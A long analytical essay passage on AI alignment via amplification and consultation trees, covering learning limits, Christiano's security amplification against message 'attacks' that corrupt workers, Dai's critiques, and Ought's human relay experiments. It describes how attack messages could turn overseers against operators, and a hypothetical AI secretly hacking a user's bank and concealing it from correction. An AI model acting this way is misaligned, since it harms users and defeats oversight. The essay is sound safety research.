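The threshold claim allows any finite number of workers, so even a factor of 80 would be acceptable. But if catching up takes all eight hours, no worker has time to add anything. Zhu's argument therefore works for short-lived workers only if catching up always takes less than a lifetime, even as the amount to catch up on grows.

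### When catching up takes the whole day

A simple model illustrates roughly when this would happen. Each worker has T hours and needs c hours to absorb each earlier result. If the next result builds on everything before it, then after n results a worker spends nc hours catching up. Progress stops when nc reaches T, so the tree never gets beyond T/c results.

A worker who has eight hours and needs 0.01 hours (36 seconds) per result can absorb at most 800 results. Adding a thousand times as many workers would not change this limit for each worker. Doubling their lifetimes or halving the time per result would raise it to 1,600. At the original rate, a person who studied for 2,000 hours a year could absorb two million results in ten years.

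The limit disappears if the next step needs only a bounded part of what the workers know. Suppose it needs 50 results, however large the library is, and workers find each one through an index. Each page of the index divides the library into ten parts and takes 0.01 hours to read.

| Results in the library | Hours to absorb all of them | Hours to find and absorb 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8 | 2.0 |
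| 1 million | 10,000 | 3.5 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 5.0 |

Other workers could do the searching, which would reduce the last column further. The dispute is about whether 50 results are enough and whether anyone knows which 50. Whoever compiles the index has to see how results are connected, including in ways nobody has used yet. An engineer can look up the strength of a steel beam without learning metallurgy, but an inventor who wants a stronger steel probably has to learn it.

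Workers could also make the library easier to learn. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes ways people have made knowledge easier to pass on, such as compressing information into rules of thumb, simplifying the steps, discovering fundamental principles and teaching. Suppose the model's library has reached 800 results. One worker reads 200 of them in two hours and spends the other six finding a principle that replaces all 200. The library then shrinks to 601 results, and progress can resume. This works only if someone who knows just a quarter of the subject can find such a principle in six hours.

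The essay *against the burden of knowledge* argues that new discoveries often completely supplant old knowledge, so later researchers may need less education than their predecessors. But a commenter points out that anyone who develops a new theory also has to master the old one, if only to explain why the new one is better. Later students may be able to skip the old theory. Both points seem right, but the commenter's matters more for short-lived workers. Their limit depends on the hardest single step that some worker has to take, and inventing a replacement theory may be harder than anything that follows.

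Distillation would save a lot of reading, because a trained model could start each day with what earlier workers had found. But the model learns to reproduce what the tree did, so the workers in the tree have to reach an idea before distillation can pass it on. The model might generalise further, but then the workers might be unable to judge whether its new ideas were any good.

### How human knowledge accumulates

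Researchers have built similar limits into models of cumulative culture, the gradual build-up of knowledge and technology that no individual could have invented alone. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) simulates people who each have a fixed amount of effort to spend in a lifetime. They first copy the previous generation's discoveries in order, then use any remaining effort to look for the next one. In one set of runs, each person had 1,000 units of effort and copying a discovery took five units, so nobody could know more than 200 discoveries.

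Knowledge stalled at an upper limit, as in the random-function example, whichever way people chose what to copy. At the limit, they spent all their effort catching up on what was already known. Larger populations did better up to a point, because someone was more likely to find the best of the 100 options available at each stage. Extra people made little difference beyond a population of about 100 when people copied the best known option at every stage, or about 1,000 when they copied everything from the most successful individual, because a larger population didn't increase what any one person could learn.

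Mesoudi also modelled a case in which learning and innovation take less effort as knowledge grows, as they might after the invention of printing or better instruments. Knowledge grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off because he assumed that learning always takes some effort. A tree whose progress is accelerating may therefore still stall later.

Mathematics education suggests how much time this learning takes. According to Mesoudi, British pupils learn mathematics in roughly the order in which people discovered it. They learn arithmetic, which the Babylonians had by about 2000 BC, at the age of five to seven, algebra at 11 to 14, and calculus, which dates from the 1680s, at 16 to 18. Even master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900. If a school teaches mathematics for four hours a week, 38 weeks a year, a pupil has had about 1,700 hours of it by the age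 of 16, or more than 200 eight-hour days. An able adult with a good teacher would learn much faster, and Yudkowsky's workers, who get from arithmetic to algebra in a day, certainly do. But they still have calculus and a good deal of more recent mathematics left to learn.

Research takes longer to learn. Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that innovators respond to accumulating knowledge by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly. Both responses reduce what each innovator can achieve alone, so they rely more on teams. In a 2005 version of the paper, Jones tested six predictions of this theory on data about individual inventors and found evidence consistent with all six. Mesoudi also reports a separate study by Jones of 294 scientists and inventors, in which the age at which they were most likely to make a major advance rose from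 about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000.

People who live one day can't spend years studying, so they would have to rely entirely on specialisation and teamwork. Modern science also spreads its knowledge over many people, but each has usually trained for years, so its success is weak evidence that people with only a day could do the same.

Mesoudi's model places every discovery in a single sequence, which he acknowledges is a limitation. Real inventors often combine ideas from separate fields. Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated this process in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. Each group started with two of ten basic traits, such as simple tools or techniques, and then went through 5,000 random events. An event could add a basic trait, combine two existing traits, modify one or lose one. A lower rate of loss represented more accurate copying, since earlier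 research had found that a trait's lifetime rises exponentially with copying accuracy.

In Lewis and Laland's simulations, small changes in the accuracy of transmission were enough to produce cumulative culture. Combining traits mattered less than accuracy but more than modifying them, and inventing new ones from scratch seemed unimportant. This is encouraging for consultation trees, because a worker might need to learn only two ideas to combine them. But the simulations track what a whole group knows, not what each person has to learn, and the groups can combine very complex traits as easily as simple ones. The model therefore doesn't show that a worker could understand two advanced theories well enough to combine them in a day.

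A shared memory can copy text perfectly, but an idea is still effectively lost if no later worker understands the note. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* describes how the time and effort of learning from poor copies put an upper limit on cultural knowledge. Better notes would raise that limit. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that people can build on one another's work after seeing only the finished products, but that teaching may help most with relatively advanced skills. Workers on a difficult subject would probably have to leave both their results and lessons that include examples and warnings about common mistakes. Writing those lessons would take up some of their eight hours.

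### How sharp the threshold is

The physicist David Deutsch uses the phrase "jump to universality" for a sudden increase in what a system can do. One of his examples in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) is Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator that printed tables after someone had set its cogs. Babbage realised that punched cards could set the cogs instead. If the machine could also punch new cards and select which to read next, it could do any calculation that a person could. These modest changes would extend its range from certain kinds of table to everything computable. Deutsch believes that people are universal too, in what they can explain and understand.

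He argues that such jumps happen only in digital systems, because they depend on correcting errors. This fits the sharp threshold for noisy gates. But workers pass the computational check easily, and the example of Babbage's machine doesn't show a similar jump in what a person can understand in a day.

Hall defines universality as the level at which a learner can improve itself without limit. He finds plenty of learners below it. Chimpanzees learn many skills but will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind, and early learning programs such as Eurisko made some progress and then stalled. He thinks the most convincing evidence for universality is the scientific community, which as a whole has no apparent upper bound even though individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans.

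Hall suggests that the average person may be just below universality and that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. He supports the IQ figure by citing a web page about IQ scores and observing that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. He also notes that IQ tests measure skills that correlate with innovation, not innovation itself. The IQ figure is therefore of little use for judging an overseer.

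Hall's argument from the scientific community also seems to apply poorly to a tree of copies. He thinks individuals often approach a problem with the wrong assumptions and get stuck, while the community can keep trying different ones until some fit. Copies of one person share assumptions. They could deliberately try others, but a person may find it hard to imagine assumptions very different from their own. So a tree of copies of one scientist might not be universal even if science is.

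A sceptic can also ask why there should be a boundary between limited and unlimited minds, and why it should fall at any particular human level. Many people never manage to learn quantum physics. The usual reply is that they would need more time and better teaching. A person of ordinary ability might well come to understand an advanced theorem after studying it for a lifetime with experts always available. This seems plausible, but a one-day worker lacks the time, and a tree of such workers trying to discover the theorem has no experts on it to consult.

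Evolution gives a reason to expect the threshold to be close to human ability. If it were far lower, a less intelligent species would have crossed it earlier and started accumulating knowledge before humans did. If the threshold is that close, some people might be below it. The argument assumes that earlier species lacked intelligence and not something else, such as accurate copying. In simulations for *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, learning from others and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy exceeded 85%, but only if learning from others was already widespread. When individuals mostly learned alone at the start, accuracy had to be close to 100%. The researchers note that their assumptions may exaggerate this effect, but the result suggests that a threshold can depend on how a group already learns as well as on what its members can do.

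In one account of universality, a learner below the threshold needs trial and error to correct it, while a learner above it can keep building new ideas on its own. People who expect gradual change have a different objection, which is that people already use tools to make better tools and knowledge to find more knowledge, so it isn't clear why one more source of progress should be much more powerful.

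A limit can be sharp even if speed changes gradually with the overseer's ability. Suppose the time workers need to catch up eventually settles at a fixed level as the library grows. If one overseer's workers need 7.9 of their eight hours, their relay can continue indefinitely at one-eightieth of full speed, but if another's need 8.1 hours, their relay stops. The two overseers have almost the same ability, and both would probably look hopeless in a short experiment. Further above the threshold, small improvements in ability give small improvements in speed.

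If this is right, the threshold IQ depends on the subject, the quality of the notes and, above all, how long the workers live. Someone who falls just short with eight hours might be well above it with sixteen.

### Testing an overseer on an unfamiliar subject

The overseer's education matters as well as their ability. Copies of a physicist start the day knowing calculus and could presumably write the relativity textbook. An equally hard subject for them would be one as far beyond what they know as relativity is beyond someone who has never seen calculus. A test should therefore use a subject that the overseer hasn't studied and that a similar person would need at least several months to learn. For a language model, the subject should be one that doesn't appear in its training data.

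The experimenter could give the tree an ordinary student's books and an empty shared memory. After the workers had built up their notes, the tree would have to solve new problems, explain its solutions and find the flaws in plausible but misleading explanations. An overseer passes if the tree eventually does about as well as a student who has had months to learn, and if the time each new worker needs to catch up levels off at less than a day as the notes accumulate. To test discovery as well as learning, the experimenter would have to leave some important results out of the books and see whether the workers found them.

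If the workers fail, they would take longer and longer to catch up, until they had no time left to add anything. Adding more workers would then make little difference, but longer lifetimes would help. If the simple model is right, doubling the lifetime would roughly double the number of results before progress stopped. A tree might also solve the problems but miss the flaws in the misleading explanations. This would also count as failure, because its workers would probably have learned to carry out a procedure without understanding the subject.

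## Whether questions small enough to be safe are still enough

Workers can catch up on a subject faster if they can read more at once. But a long message might contain an argument, a threat or a trick that turns a worker against the people the tree is meant to help. Christiano therefore proposes showing each worker only very simple questions. This makes the workers safer but less able, so a person who clears the threshold when reading whole pages might fall below it when reading ten words at a time.

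### Attacks on workers

Christiano calls a sequence of messages an attack if it makes a worker stop behaving cooperatively. Voting among copies of a worker does not protect against an attack, because it works on every copy that reads it. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* adds that a corrupted worker can pass the attack on to others, and that an attack can start in more places in a larger tree.

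Security amplification is Christiano's name for building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Suppose every question has some complexity k, and workers can keep splitting questions into simpler ones until they reach foundational questions, which are too simple to split. Let k⁰ be the complexity of foundational questions and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on a single worker.

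Christiano hopes that kᴬ is greater than k⁰. The group could then split any question as complex as kᴬ or more before any worker read it whole, so each worker would see only pieces too simple to contain an attack. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than kᴬ. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack, and after enough rounds of this grouping, no attack of feasible complexity would remain.

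### Splitting a question that nobody has read

Christiano's method for this is called meta-execution. Each message contains a short text and pointers, which are labels that let workers pass on data without looking at it. A worker can open a pointer, create another worker, send a question that includes unopened pointers, or reply.

For example, a worker might receive the question "Was [1] a cause of the Great Depression?", where [1] is a pointer to a long description of some event. Without opening it, the worker can ask a colleague "When did [1] happen?" The colleague opens the pointer, sees only "[2], followed by [3]", and asks others whether [2] or [3] mentions a date. Together, the workers can find the date even though none of them reads the whole description.

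The system also turns its answer into text for the user in pieces, asking for the first character, then for the rest of the string, and so on. It can reduce each request to yes-or-no questions.

Ought notes that recursion and pointers are enough for universal computation. Keeping messages short therefore doesn't prevent a system from passing the check on computation, since one rule of a small Turing machine fits into a few words. It is much less clear whether workers who see so little can still reason in ways they can vouch for.

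### Measuring complexity

Christiano measures a question's complexity by how likely it is to come up. He imagines picking questions at random by a mixture of methods, none of them deliberately harmful. Sometimes he would write a random string, ask about an event in his life, or arrange all possible questions in a hierarchy and flip coins to move down it. Half of the time, he would pick a random question and then choose one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, then

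k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a hundred million has about 27. The scale also measures how hard someone has searched. An attacker who tries a million random questions and sends the most effective one has applied about 20 bits of selection.

Splitting a question doesn't automatically produce simpler ones. Suppose every question leads to 16 subquestions. One way to arrive at a subquestion Q′ is to pick one of the questions that lead to it (Q₁, Q₂ and so on) and then choose Q′ from its 16 subquestions. Christiano's process works this way half of the time, so the probability of Q′ is at least

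µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 32.

If Q′ could have come from M equally likely questions, it is at least M/32 times as likely as each of them. To guarantee that Q′ is simpler than the original question, M has to be more than 32. Q′ must therefore leave more than 32 candidates for the original, which means leaving out about 5 bits of information (log₂ 32 = 5).

| Questions it could have come from | Information left out | Complexity of the subquestion |
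|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 bits | up to 2 bits higher |
| 32 | 5 bits | no higher |
| 128 | 7 bits | at least 2 bits lower |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | at least 5 bits lower |

"When did [1] happen?" easily leaves out enough of the original question, because it could come from a question about the Great Depression, the Spanish flu or thousands of other things, but "Was [1] one of the main causes of the Great Depression?" includes almost all of it.

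If each layer removes only a little complexity, the tree becomes enormous. Going from 100 bits to 27 at 2 bits per layer takes 37 layers, and the last would contain more than 10⁴⁴ questions unless the tree reused answers. At 5 bits per layer, 15 layers and about 10¹⁸ questions are enough. The threshold claim allows any finite number of workers, so the tree's size affects only the amount of work required. The numbers may be lower, because the other methods in the mixture can produce simple questions directly.

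Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition of complexity and expects that a better one is possible, so k⁰ and kᴬ, which depend on it, are provisional too. He thinks an important ingredient will be a way of splitting questions in which any small set of subquestions arises from a much larger set of questions. Without that property, workers might keep cycling through a small family of complex questions and never reach simpler ones.

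### How small is safe

A limit on complexity is also a limit on the number of questions, because at most 10⁸ different questions can each have a probability of one in 10⁸ or more. Christiano feels fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions not to contain an attack and quite unsafe with 10³⁰. He doesn't know where in between attacks would begin. Saunders converts the two figures into approximate message sizes:

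| Type of message | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Even the larger messages are only about as long as one long sentence, and Christiano already considers them unsafe.

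He is confident in the lower figure partly because people could carry out a search to test it. Someone who wrote a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. He suspects that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so testing whether 100 million random questions contain an attack seems easy to him. The overseer he has in mind is a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who knows about every danger colleagues can think of. He would be surprised if the search succeeded against such a person, and if it did, he thinks training could probably make the person more resistant.

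Finding no attacks in a random sample of questions would be only limited reassurance. If 100 million random questions contain no attacks, we can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 million such questions are attacks. But a tree of a trillion questions could still contain about 30,000 of them.

Checking every question on a fixed list avoids this problem. At 30 seconds each, 100 million questions would take 500 person-years, which is expensive but possible. A list of 10³⁰ questions is far too long for anyone to check.

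### The impoverished overseer

This restriction effectively replaces the original person in the tree with what Christiano calls an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions. This overseer will lack some of the original person's abilities, and Christiano proposes to accept that loss.

His main example is translation, which Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the proposal, suggested to him. A person who has read many English phrases alongside their French translations learns to predict one from the other. They may be able to use this knowledge only by translating, not by explaining it to anyone. If no worker may read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the tree may contain no knowledge of French, and its only output may be advice to consult a dictionary.

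In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argues that more important abilities would be lost in the same way. A reader with a shallow grasp of the language can miss that a sentence is ambiguous, so workers who saw only fragments would take requests too literally and not notice their mistakes. Being helpful while leaving the user in control also depends on judgement that people can't fully put into words. They form a picture of the user, interpret the request, and weigh it against the user's values.

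Dai describes a user who asks for help making money, and whose AI system secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know that the user considers this wrong. Christiano replies that this would be a failure of competence, not corrigibility, unless the system hid the theft to avoid being corrected. He expects a competent system to avoid such an obvious mistake. The distinction seems fair, but the threshold claim is about competence, so the example still counts against an overseer whose trees can't become competent enough to avoid this mistake.

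Christiano thinks the key question is whether the impoverished overseer is still universal. A tree can lack knowledge of French and still reason well enough to learn it. He hopes the tree can use outside sources, including books, data and human experts, to recover what it has lost and store it in the system's memory. The tree would have to weigh each source's benefits against the risk of an attack. He admits this doesn't remove the danger, but thinks it may separate that danger from the problem of training the system.

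Dai questions why developers shouldn't just train an ordinary machine learning system on the outside sources if the early workers contribute little except literal-minded rule-following. Dai also argues that human experts are as vulnerable as the overseer. Showing them large pieces of a problem risks corrupting them, but small pieces don't draw out everything they know.

Christiano answers the first objection by arguing that amplification can turn a method that works but is impossibly slow into a competitive system. He also thinks that people, even when they see very little, can do much more than any handwritten set of rules. The second objection is harder to answer because it repeats the original dilemma, with the expert in place of the worker.

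### Translating in pieces

In the discussion below Dai's post, Christiano suggests that workers could still translate a sentence by first representing its meaning and then expressing that meaning in the other language. To find the meaning, they would divide the sentence in two at every possible place, ask what each part could mean, and judge which combination was most plausible. They would do the same with each part, and consult large collections of text to see how people use a phrase.

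Dai asked him to try this on a 20-word sentence saying that some of the undisciplined children in a class couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds. Dividing the sentence this way would take 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, questions about the meanings of its parts if the workers started afresh each time. The sentence has only 210 different parts, so reusing answers would save nearly all of that work.

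The sentence could also mean that the undisciplined children in general tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano thought the workers might find this meaning only after searching a very large collection of text or trying many similar meanings. An attentive reader could notice it just by reading the whole sentence.

Dai compares the workers in such schemes to "human transistors". He doubts that people can pass on what they know about translation through small questions, and suspects they would have to imitate a translation program step by step, like the workers in Yudkowsky's Chinese Room Bureaucracy. Christiano's workers do use some understanding, since they judge whether a phrase is an idiom and whether a meaning is plausible. But they rely on explicit linguistics, and if linguists have missed an important concept, every worker will lack it.

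Feedback would not easily fix this. When a neural network translates badly, training can adjust every part that contributed to the mistake, and a person debugging a translation program can look at an intermediate result and sense that it is wrong. Dai doesn't see how a tree of workers could do either, because no worker sees enough of the sentence. Christiano would add the failure to a store of experience that later workers consult. He also aims for a tree that makes fewer errors than a conventionally trained system in the first place.

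Christiano is more optimistic about images. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One debater may say the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this with a claim about the angle between two lines. If they still disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano thinks the honest debater can win quite easily, and he takes this as a strong sign that amplification can classify images.

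The game suggests that a judge can check a correct description in tiny pieces, though three informal rounds are not much evidence. The debaters could see the entire picture, but workers who never see it would also have to find the correct description, perhaps by trying an enormous number of alternatives.

### A table that can reason

The workers receive only a fixed set of questions, so a lookup table of one person's answers could replace them all. If the impoverished overseer is universal, the tree can produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by consulting this one finite table enough times.

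Some such core must exist if people are universal at all, since it could include every question a person can express in a lifetime. But a table of all those questions would be impossibly large and full of potential attacks. Christiano thinks finding a small core probably requires a better understanding of intelligence. He considers this a natural problem for philosophically minded researchers such as those at MIRI, and the most likely way for their kind of research to be useful. He expects the core to contain ways of working on philosophical questions rather than ready answers.

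If amplification works well, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core that people understand, and about a 50% chance that it will use a messy core learned from human behaviour. In his exchange with Christiano, Dai points out that nobody yet knows whether people working on such small inputs are universal. He also worries that human thinking may depend on changes in the brain during learning, which a list of answers would not capture.

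A worker's one-day lifetime matters less with the table, because its entries are fixed in advance and the people who write them can spend much longer than a day on a difficult one. In the same discussion, Saunders suggests giving overseers long training in AI safety and a manual on how small questions can mislead. This preparation could make each answer wiser, but workers would still know nothing about the parts of the problem hidden from them while the tree is running.

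### Low and high bandwidth

Saunders calls an overseer restricted in this way "low-bandwidth" and one who can read as much as time allows "high-bandwidth". He thinks people often judge amplification by imagining the high-bandwidth version, which feels familiar, and then become more confident in it because Christiano is confident. As Saunders understands it, Christiano considers the low-bandwidth version more likely to work, so his confidence is about a different version from the one they imagined.

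The high-bandwidth version could draw on ordinary common sense, and developers could build some form of it with existing methods. It is weak on security, though Christiano thinks special training of the distilled system might still make it safe, and Saunders considers it a possible stopgap for limited tasks. The low-bandwidth version might stay secure as it grows, but Saunders doesn't think it really learns from humans how to reason. People would have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI system would learn from that.

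They would also have to work out how to split questions without creating a new danger. Christiano's example is a tree with the question "What does the user want?" followed by "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look harmless, but the answer to the second may be a plan that is based on a mistaken picture of the user's wishes and prevents the user from correcting it. He recommends asking what the system should do given its best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user. A worker has to know why the difference matters, so the overseer needs some expertise even when the questions are very simple.

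If people fail when they can read whole pages, they will also fail when they can read only a few words. Saunders thinks that if they succeed with whole pages, it may be possible to split each of their tasks further, but someone would have to show that this works.

### The gap between capable and safe

Let kᵁ be the lowest limit on question complexity at which the overseer's workers are still universal. The proposal needs kᵁ to be lower than kᴬ. Christiano's hope that k⁰ is lower than kᴬ is not enough, because k⁰ marks only the point where splitting ends. Workers could split a French sentence into single letters, which would be safe to read, but they might learn almost nothing about the sentence's meaning.

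Suppose universality requires questions of up to 60 bits (kᵁ), and the simplest attack has 50 (kᴬ). A limit of 45 bits keeps the workers safe, but the tree stops gaining capability at some point. A limit of 60 bits lets the tree reach any capability but also lets attacks through. Developers would then have to lower kᵁ by finding better ways to split questions, or raise kᴬ by training the overseer to resist attacks.

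To test this, an experimenter could start with tasks that the tree solves when workers read whole pages, then shorten the messages step by step. At each length, the tree could use as many extra workers as it needed, while a separate team searched for attacks. An overseer passes if, at some length, the tree still solves the tasks and a thorough search finds no attack. The search could cover every possible input only for very short messages, so a pass at longer lengths would be provisional.

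An overseer fails if no message length meets both requirements. If messages were short enough that every attack the team tried failed, adding workers would eventually stop raising the tree's score. Longer messages would raise the score again, but the team would then find some that turned the workers against their operators.

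## What experiments with people have shown

In his exchange with Yudkowsky on MIRI's website, Christiano suggested settling their dispute about decomposition with experiments on simple tasks where they expect different results. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran the trials that come closest to this proposal. The tasks in these trials did not come from that exchange, so the results are only indirect evidence about the dispute.

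### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need both a mathematical idea and a working program (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving math problems by relay*). One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

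The first player received only the problem, then made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes a second player took over both, then a third, and so on until someone found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

The players started 40 problems and solved four, but they worked for only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so many relays stopped before a solo programmer could have been expected to finish. Fifteen of the problems had five players or fewer and so got at most 50 minutes of work. Ought also had no proper comparison group of people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay.

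The individual relays are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the answer in three attempts. Another relay ended after 13 attempts with an answer wrong by only 0.00000001. The longest relay had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total and made substantial progress. But one line of their program mishandled the first digit of a number, and the mistake was still there when the last player stopped. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was rarely enough. If several players had written each part of the program separately and compared results, they might have caught the mistake, but the relay had no such step.

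One participant, commenting on the write-up, remembers sometimes opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading it took all ten minutes the participant had. The participant made the most progress when a previous player had left a self-contained task. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

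Players also tried to improve the notes by labelling their contributions, so that later players could see what to skip, and by spending some turns tidying up. In at least one document, they proposed that some players only organise information for the others. Ought did not test whether this would have made unsolved problems solvable.

More explanation is not always better, either. In the wheel experiment mentioned earlier, passing on a theory of how the wheel worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers suspected that the theory led people to stop experimenting too early.

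According to a harsher, second-hand account of the relay, the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work until one player, usually the same one, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn. The record of Prize Strings suggests that this didn't always happen, but a problem that one person can solve in one turn doesn't test decomposition.

Before anyone had played a relay, at least one researcher sympathetic to decomposition expected trouble. This researcher guessed that a problem that takes one person five hours would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns, which would require over 1,500 players. For a 45-minute problem, the researcher thought it plausible that the fifth player would work out the answer alone and ignore everyone before them. If both sides expect a trial to go badly, its failure does little to decide between them.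 Goldhaber, who led the project, doesn't think the outcome shows much about the larger question, since the problems, the teams or the software could have caused it.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019 Ought ran experiments with software called Mosaic, which shows each person only one question from a tree of questions. Ought also stopped asking people to break down tasks themselves and instead had them judge arguments that an expert had already broken down.

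*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports the main result. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

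The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations. Judges were limited by the amount of text, usually a few hundred characters, rather than by a fixed number of minutes. At least four people judged every step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

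Ought collected 2,722 judgements. It does not say how many people made them, although more than 60 people were working on its experiments in late 2019. The table compares full arguments with two simpler versions, one with no evidence and one with a single layer of quotations.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
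| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a two-layer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%, so the two-layer arguments helped somewhat. With them, the system accepted only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. The gap between one layer and two is only about half its standard error. Ought accepts that the experiment doesn't show whether the second layer made a difference, and this comparison mattered most for larger trees.

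The reported figures also overstate accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. For the two-layer arguments, the rule accepted a step if practically the lowest of the judges' estimates was above 23%. Requiring the median estimate to be above 75% instead reduces accuracy to 55%. The choice of rule matters this much because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

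Some of the mistakes came from context that didn't fit into a short quotation. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. It was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, such as a mention that one character had graduated from college, but no single short passage did. A reviewer can also praise a film through two paragraphs of description without writing one sentence that shows much approval.

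Other mistakes came from gaps in the reasoning. In one case, an expert argued that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The expert supported this with subclaims that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review.

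Under a rule that Ought used to study errors, the system accepted nine false claims. In eight cases, judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. This is a more ordinary failure than an obfuscated argument, because someone who had read the review could see what was wrong. Longer rebuttals in the expert's own words might have prevented some of these errors, but Ought had not tried them.

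The experiment is a limited test of the threshold claim because the experts did the hardest part, which was producing the decompositions. They worked for Ought, had read the entire review, and chose claims that would suit a two-layer argument. The judges only had to recognise a good decomposition, while workers in a consultation tree also have to produce one. Some judges also saw several steps of the same argument, which gave them context they weren't supposed to have. Ought asked judges to report this and excluded the judgements they flagged.

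### Why Ought stopped

Ought hoped that deeper trees would eventually let people check claims about whole collections of books. In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai said the results were not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had mentioned.

Ought explained its change of direction in answers to readers' questions in August 2022. It had found that choosing the right task was about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, it often couldn't tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. Its findings seemed brittle and unlikely to hold in real use.

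By then Ought was building a research assistant called Elicit from language models. Its chief executive describes this as a natural continuation of the work with people. Ought reports in *Elicit* that the system divides a literature review into about ten kinds of task, such as finding papers, summarising them and extracting details. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, it might check whether there was a placebo, and then whether a particular paragraph mentions one.

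Choosing a practical task gave Ought a clearer way to judge what was useful, but it avoided the hardest part of the dispute. Researchers already have explicit procedures for reviewing literature, which Ought could study and copy. Yudkowsky's workers have to invent a method that nobody in the tree understands, and they have no explicit procedure for doing so.

### What happens when crowd workers get smaller pieces

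Research on crowd work, in which companies divide simple jobs among strangers on the internet, gives a better comparison of large and small pieces. In *Break It Down*, Cheng and colleagues (2015) compared whole arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks with the same tasks divided into very small ones. The small tasks took longer in total, but the results were better and interruptions seemed to do less damage.

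This is mildly encouraging for decomposition. If working in small pieces takes longer but improves quality, more workers can make up for the lost time. But there are well-known ways to divide all three tasks. Adding two digits requires knowing little besides the number carried over from the previous column, whereas a person repairing a program may need to know why someone else wrote it a certain way.

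More complicated work has been harder to divide. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, followed 22 workers in six online teams that were building websites. Each team had a workflow, a plan that split the project into tasks and set their order. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often prevented them from changing the plan when they found it no longer made sense. The researchers argue that complex goals always require such changes, and that fixed workflows may therefore never be enough to achieve them.

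A consultation tree is more flexible than a fixed workflow because a worker can read one answer before deciding what to ask next. But workers lower in the tree still can't easily get the plan changed. Suppose a worker asked to choose a motor for a pump realises that the building doesn't need a pump. The worker can say so in the answer, but the colleague who asked for the motor may not know why anyone wanted the pump and can only pass the remark upwards. Every summary on the way to someone who can change the plan has to include it. A shared memory would help if the right person knew to look there.

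### Sceptics and the example of real companies

Sceptics of decomposition think Ought's results were predictable from ordinary working life. They compare HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. Real bureaucracies contain mostly decent people trying to help, yet they work badly because coordinating people and passing information between them is hard. Adding people usually makes this worse.

Engineering teams illustrate the objection. Ten people can design a better product than any of them could alone, but they explain things to each other constantly and end up with overlapping knowledge of the whole project. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing the software, or by finding out that the customer never needed such a precise laser. If 100 people each spent a tenth as long on the project, perhaps none of them would know enough to notice either solution.

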